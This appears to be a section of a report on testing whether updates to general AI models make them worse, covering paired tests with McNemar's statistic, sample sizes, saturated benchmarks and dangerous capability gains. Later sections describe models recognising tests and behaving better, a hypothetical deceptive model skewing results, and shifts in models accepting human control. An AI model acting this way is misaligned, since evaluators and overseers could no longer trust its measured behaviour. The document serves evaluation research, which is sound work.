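1. Choose questions that represent the intended use. Keep the system prompt, tools and reasoning setting the same for both versions.
2. Run the old version twice to find out how many answers change without an update.
3. Run the new version and count the answers that flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
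4. Use McNemar's test to check whether the flips are more common in one direction than chance would explain.
5. If decisions depend on a score, choose a new cut-off on one set of questions and check it on another.
6. Test the uses where mistakes cost most with a larger set of questions.

Suppose that 960 questions give these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 732 | 60 |
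| Old version wrong | 36 | 132 |

After the update, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 82.5% to 80.0%, with a margin of error of 2 points. McNemar's test excludes the 864 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong. Of the other 96, b = 60 flipped from right to wrong and c = 36 from wrong to right, so the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 36)²/96 = 6.0. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

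The number of questions needed depends on how many answers flip between right and wrong after the update. If 10% do, estimating the net change to within 2 percentage points takes about 1.96² × 0.10 / 0.02² = 960 questions.

| Share of answers that flip | Questions for a margin of 2 points | Questions for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 480 | 1,921 |
| 10% | 960 | 3,842 |
| 20% | 1,921 | 7,683 |

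Using the same questions for both versions saves a lot of work. With separate sets of questions and an accuracy of about 80%, each version would need roughly 3,070 questions to measure the difference in accuracy with a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

A test with 960 questions is still too small to detect a 2-point loss in accuracy reliably. If accuracy falls by 2 points and 10% of answers flip, the test will detect the loss only about half the time. Detecting it nine times in ten would take about 2,630 questions. Different wordings of the same question add less information than separate questions, because the answers to them tend to be similar. In two of his tests, Kaplan used six wordings of each of 30 questions and analyzed them as 30 questions, not 180.

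Running a general model on 960 questions usually takes hours at most, while validating CAD software may require sputum tests from thousands of people. Grading the model's answers can take much longer than running it. If the questions have short answers, people only need to grade the ones that differ between the two versions, since identical answers get the same grade. The wording of essays and advice almost always changes, so someone has to compare every pair.

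The last step of the test matters because serious errors are often rare in a general set of questions. Suppose a health service uses a model to answer messages and pass emergencies to a nurse. If 2% of messages are emergencies, 960 messages will contain only about 19. The service should test the model separately on several hundred emergencies. Even if the new version catches 300 out of 300, its true miss rate could be about 1%.

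*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of questions and a fresh set, and counting how often the model switches between outcomes such as answering, refusing and passing a request to a person. Someone has to inspect each switch, because it may be an improvement. The fresh questions are especially important for a hosted model, because the developer receives every question during the first run.

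Customers can act on a bad result only if they can delay the update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a new version until it passes the customer's tests. Unlike a change control plan, which a regulator approves for the developer, a gate lets customers set their own standard. But it cannot block an update if the provider changes the model without notice and keeps the same name.

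### Many tasks and no sputum test

Unlike CAD software, a general model may both write contracts and debug software, and an update can make it better at one task and worse at the other. Testing 20 tasks with 960 questions each would take 19,200 questions. At the usual 5% significance level, about one of the 20 tasks would seem to have changed by chance, even if the update had changed nothing.

Combining the tasks into one score would not solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear changes in how the model pursued its own interests and accepted human control, but the overall score stayed the same.

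For many tasks, nobody can say for certain which answer is right. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agreement between human graders on one set of technical support answers was only 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Culture and Xpert are sometimes wrong too, but they detect bacteria or their DNA, whereas the quality of advice is partly a matter of opinion.

A customer can avoid much of this difficulty by testing only its own uses of the model. Some of these have clear answers, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a payment was fraudulent. For other uses, the customer can count how many answers changed and ask experts which version they prefer. This works well for a hospital or bank with a few well-defined uses, but it does not help a regulator that wants to know whether an update is safe for everyone.

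### Tests that become too easy

A general model can become too capable for its existing tests to measure. For the November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

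When a model can do nearly every task in a set, its estimated ability depends on a few hard tasks and on how researchers analyse them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

Easy questions are still useful for detecting whether an update has made a model worse. If the old version answers 98% of questions correctly, the new version could get any of those wrong but can improve on only the remaining 2%. To measure improvement, evaluators can add harder questions and run both versions on them, while keeping some old questions so they can compare the results with earlier tests.

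Comparisons over time may also be more reliable than individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A bridging test has the same advantage because an error in the questions that affects both model versions equally will not change the difference between their scores.

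### Models that recognise a test

Unlike CAD software, a general model may detect a test and behave better than it would with real users. Kaplan reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

If the new version of a model can recognise test questions, a comparison with the old version can be invalid even when both answer identical questions. Suppose the old version behaves badly on 5% of questions. The new version would behave badly on 8% in real use, but it recognises half the questions as tests and behaves perfectly on those. The evaluator will measure 4% and report an improvement.

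Evaluators can make the test more realistic by using real requests, with private details removed, or by running the new version on live requests without showing users its answers. They can also check whether results differ on the questions that look most like tests. Kaplan did this and found no sign that the model's recognising a test had affected his results, though he could not rule it out. These methods are probably good enough for checking whether a model still summarises invoices correctly. They are weaker for detecting deception, because a deceptive model has a reason to behave well whenever it might be in a test. To detect deception, evaluators also need access to the model's internal workings and to records of its behaviour in real use.

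### Improvements that create new risks

Better CAD software finds more tuberculosis or refers fewer healthy people, and neither change makes the software more dangerous. But a general model that gets better at programming may also get better at breaking into computers. It would still pass a non-inferiority test, which checks only for worse performance.

Faster AI research is another example. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Each model that contributed could have passed a non-inferiority test against its predecessor.

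McNemar's test can detect gains as well as losses, but statistical significance is the wrong standard for a serious danger. If the old version broke into none of 100 test systems and the new one broke into five, the difference would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level, yet a developer should investigate even the first success.

Evaluators can address this by setting an upper limit for each dangerous ability, alongside the lower limit for useful ones. An update would fail if it made the model much worse at useful tasks or pushed a dangerous ability above its limit. This works for dangers that someone has thought to test, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. Experts also need time to explore the new version freely and look for other dangers, because questions written for the old version may not test abilities that only the new one has.
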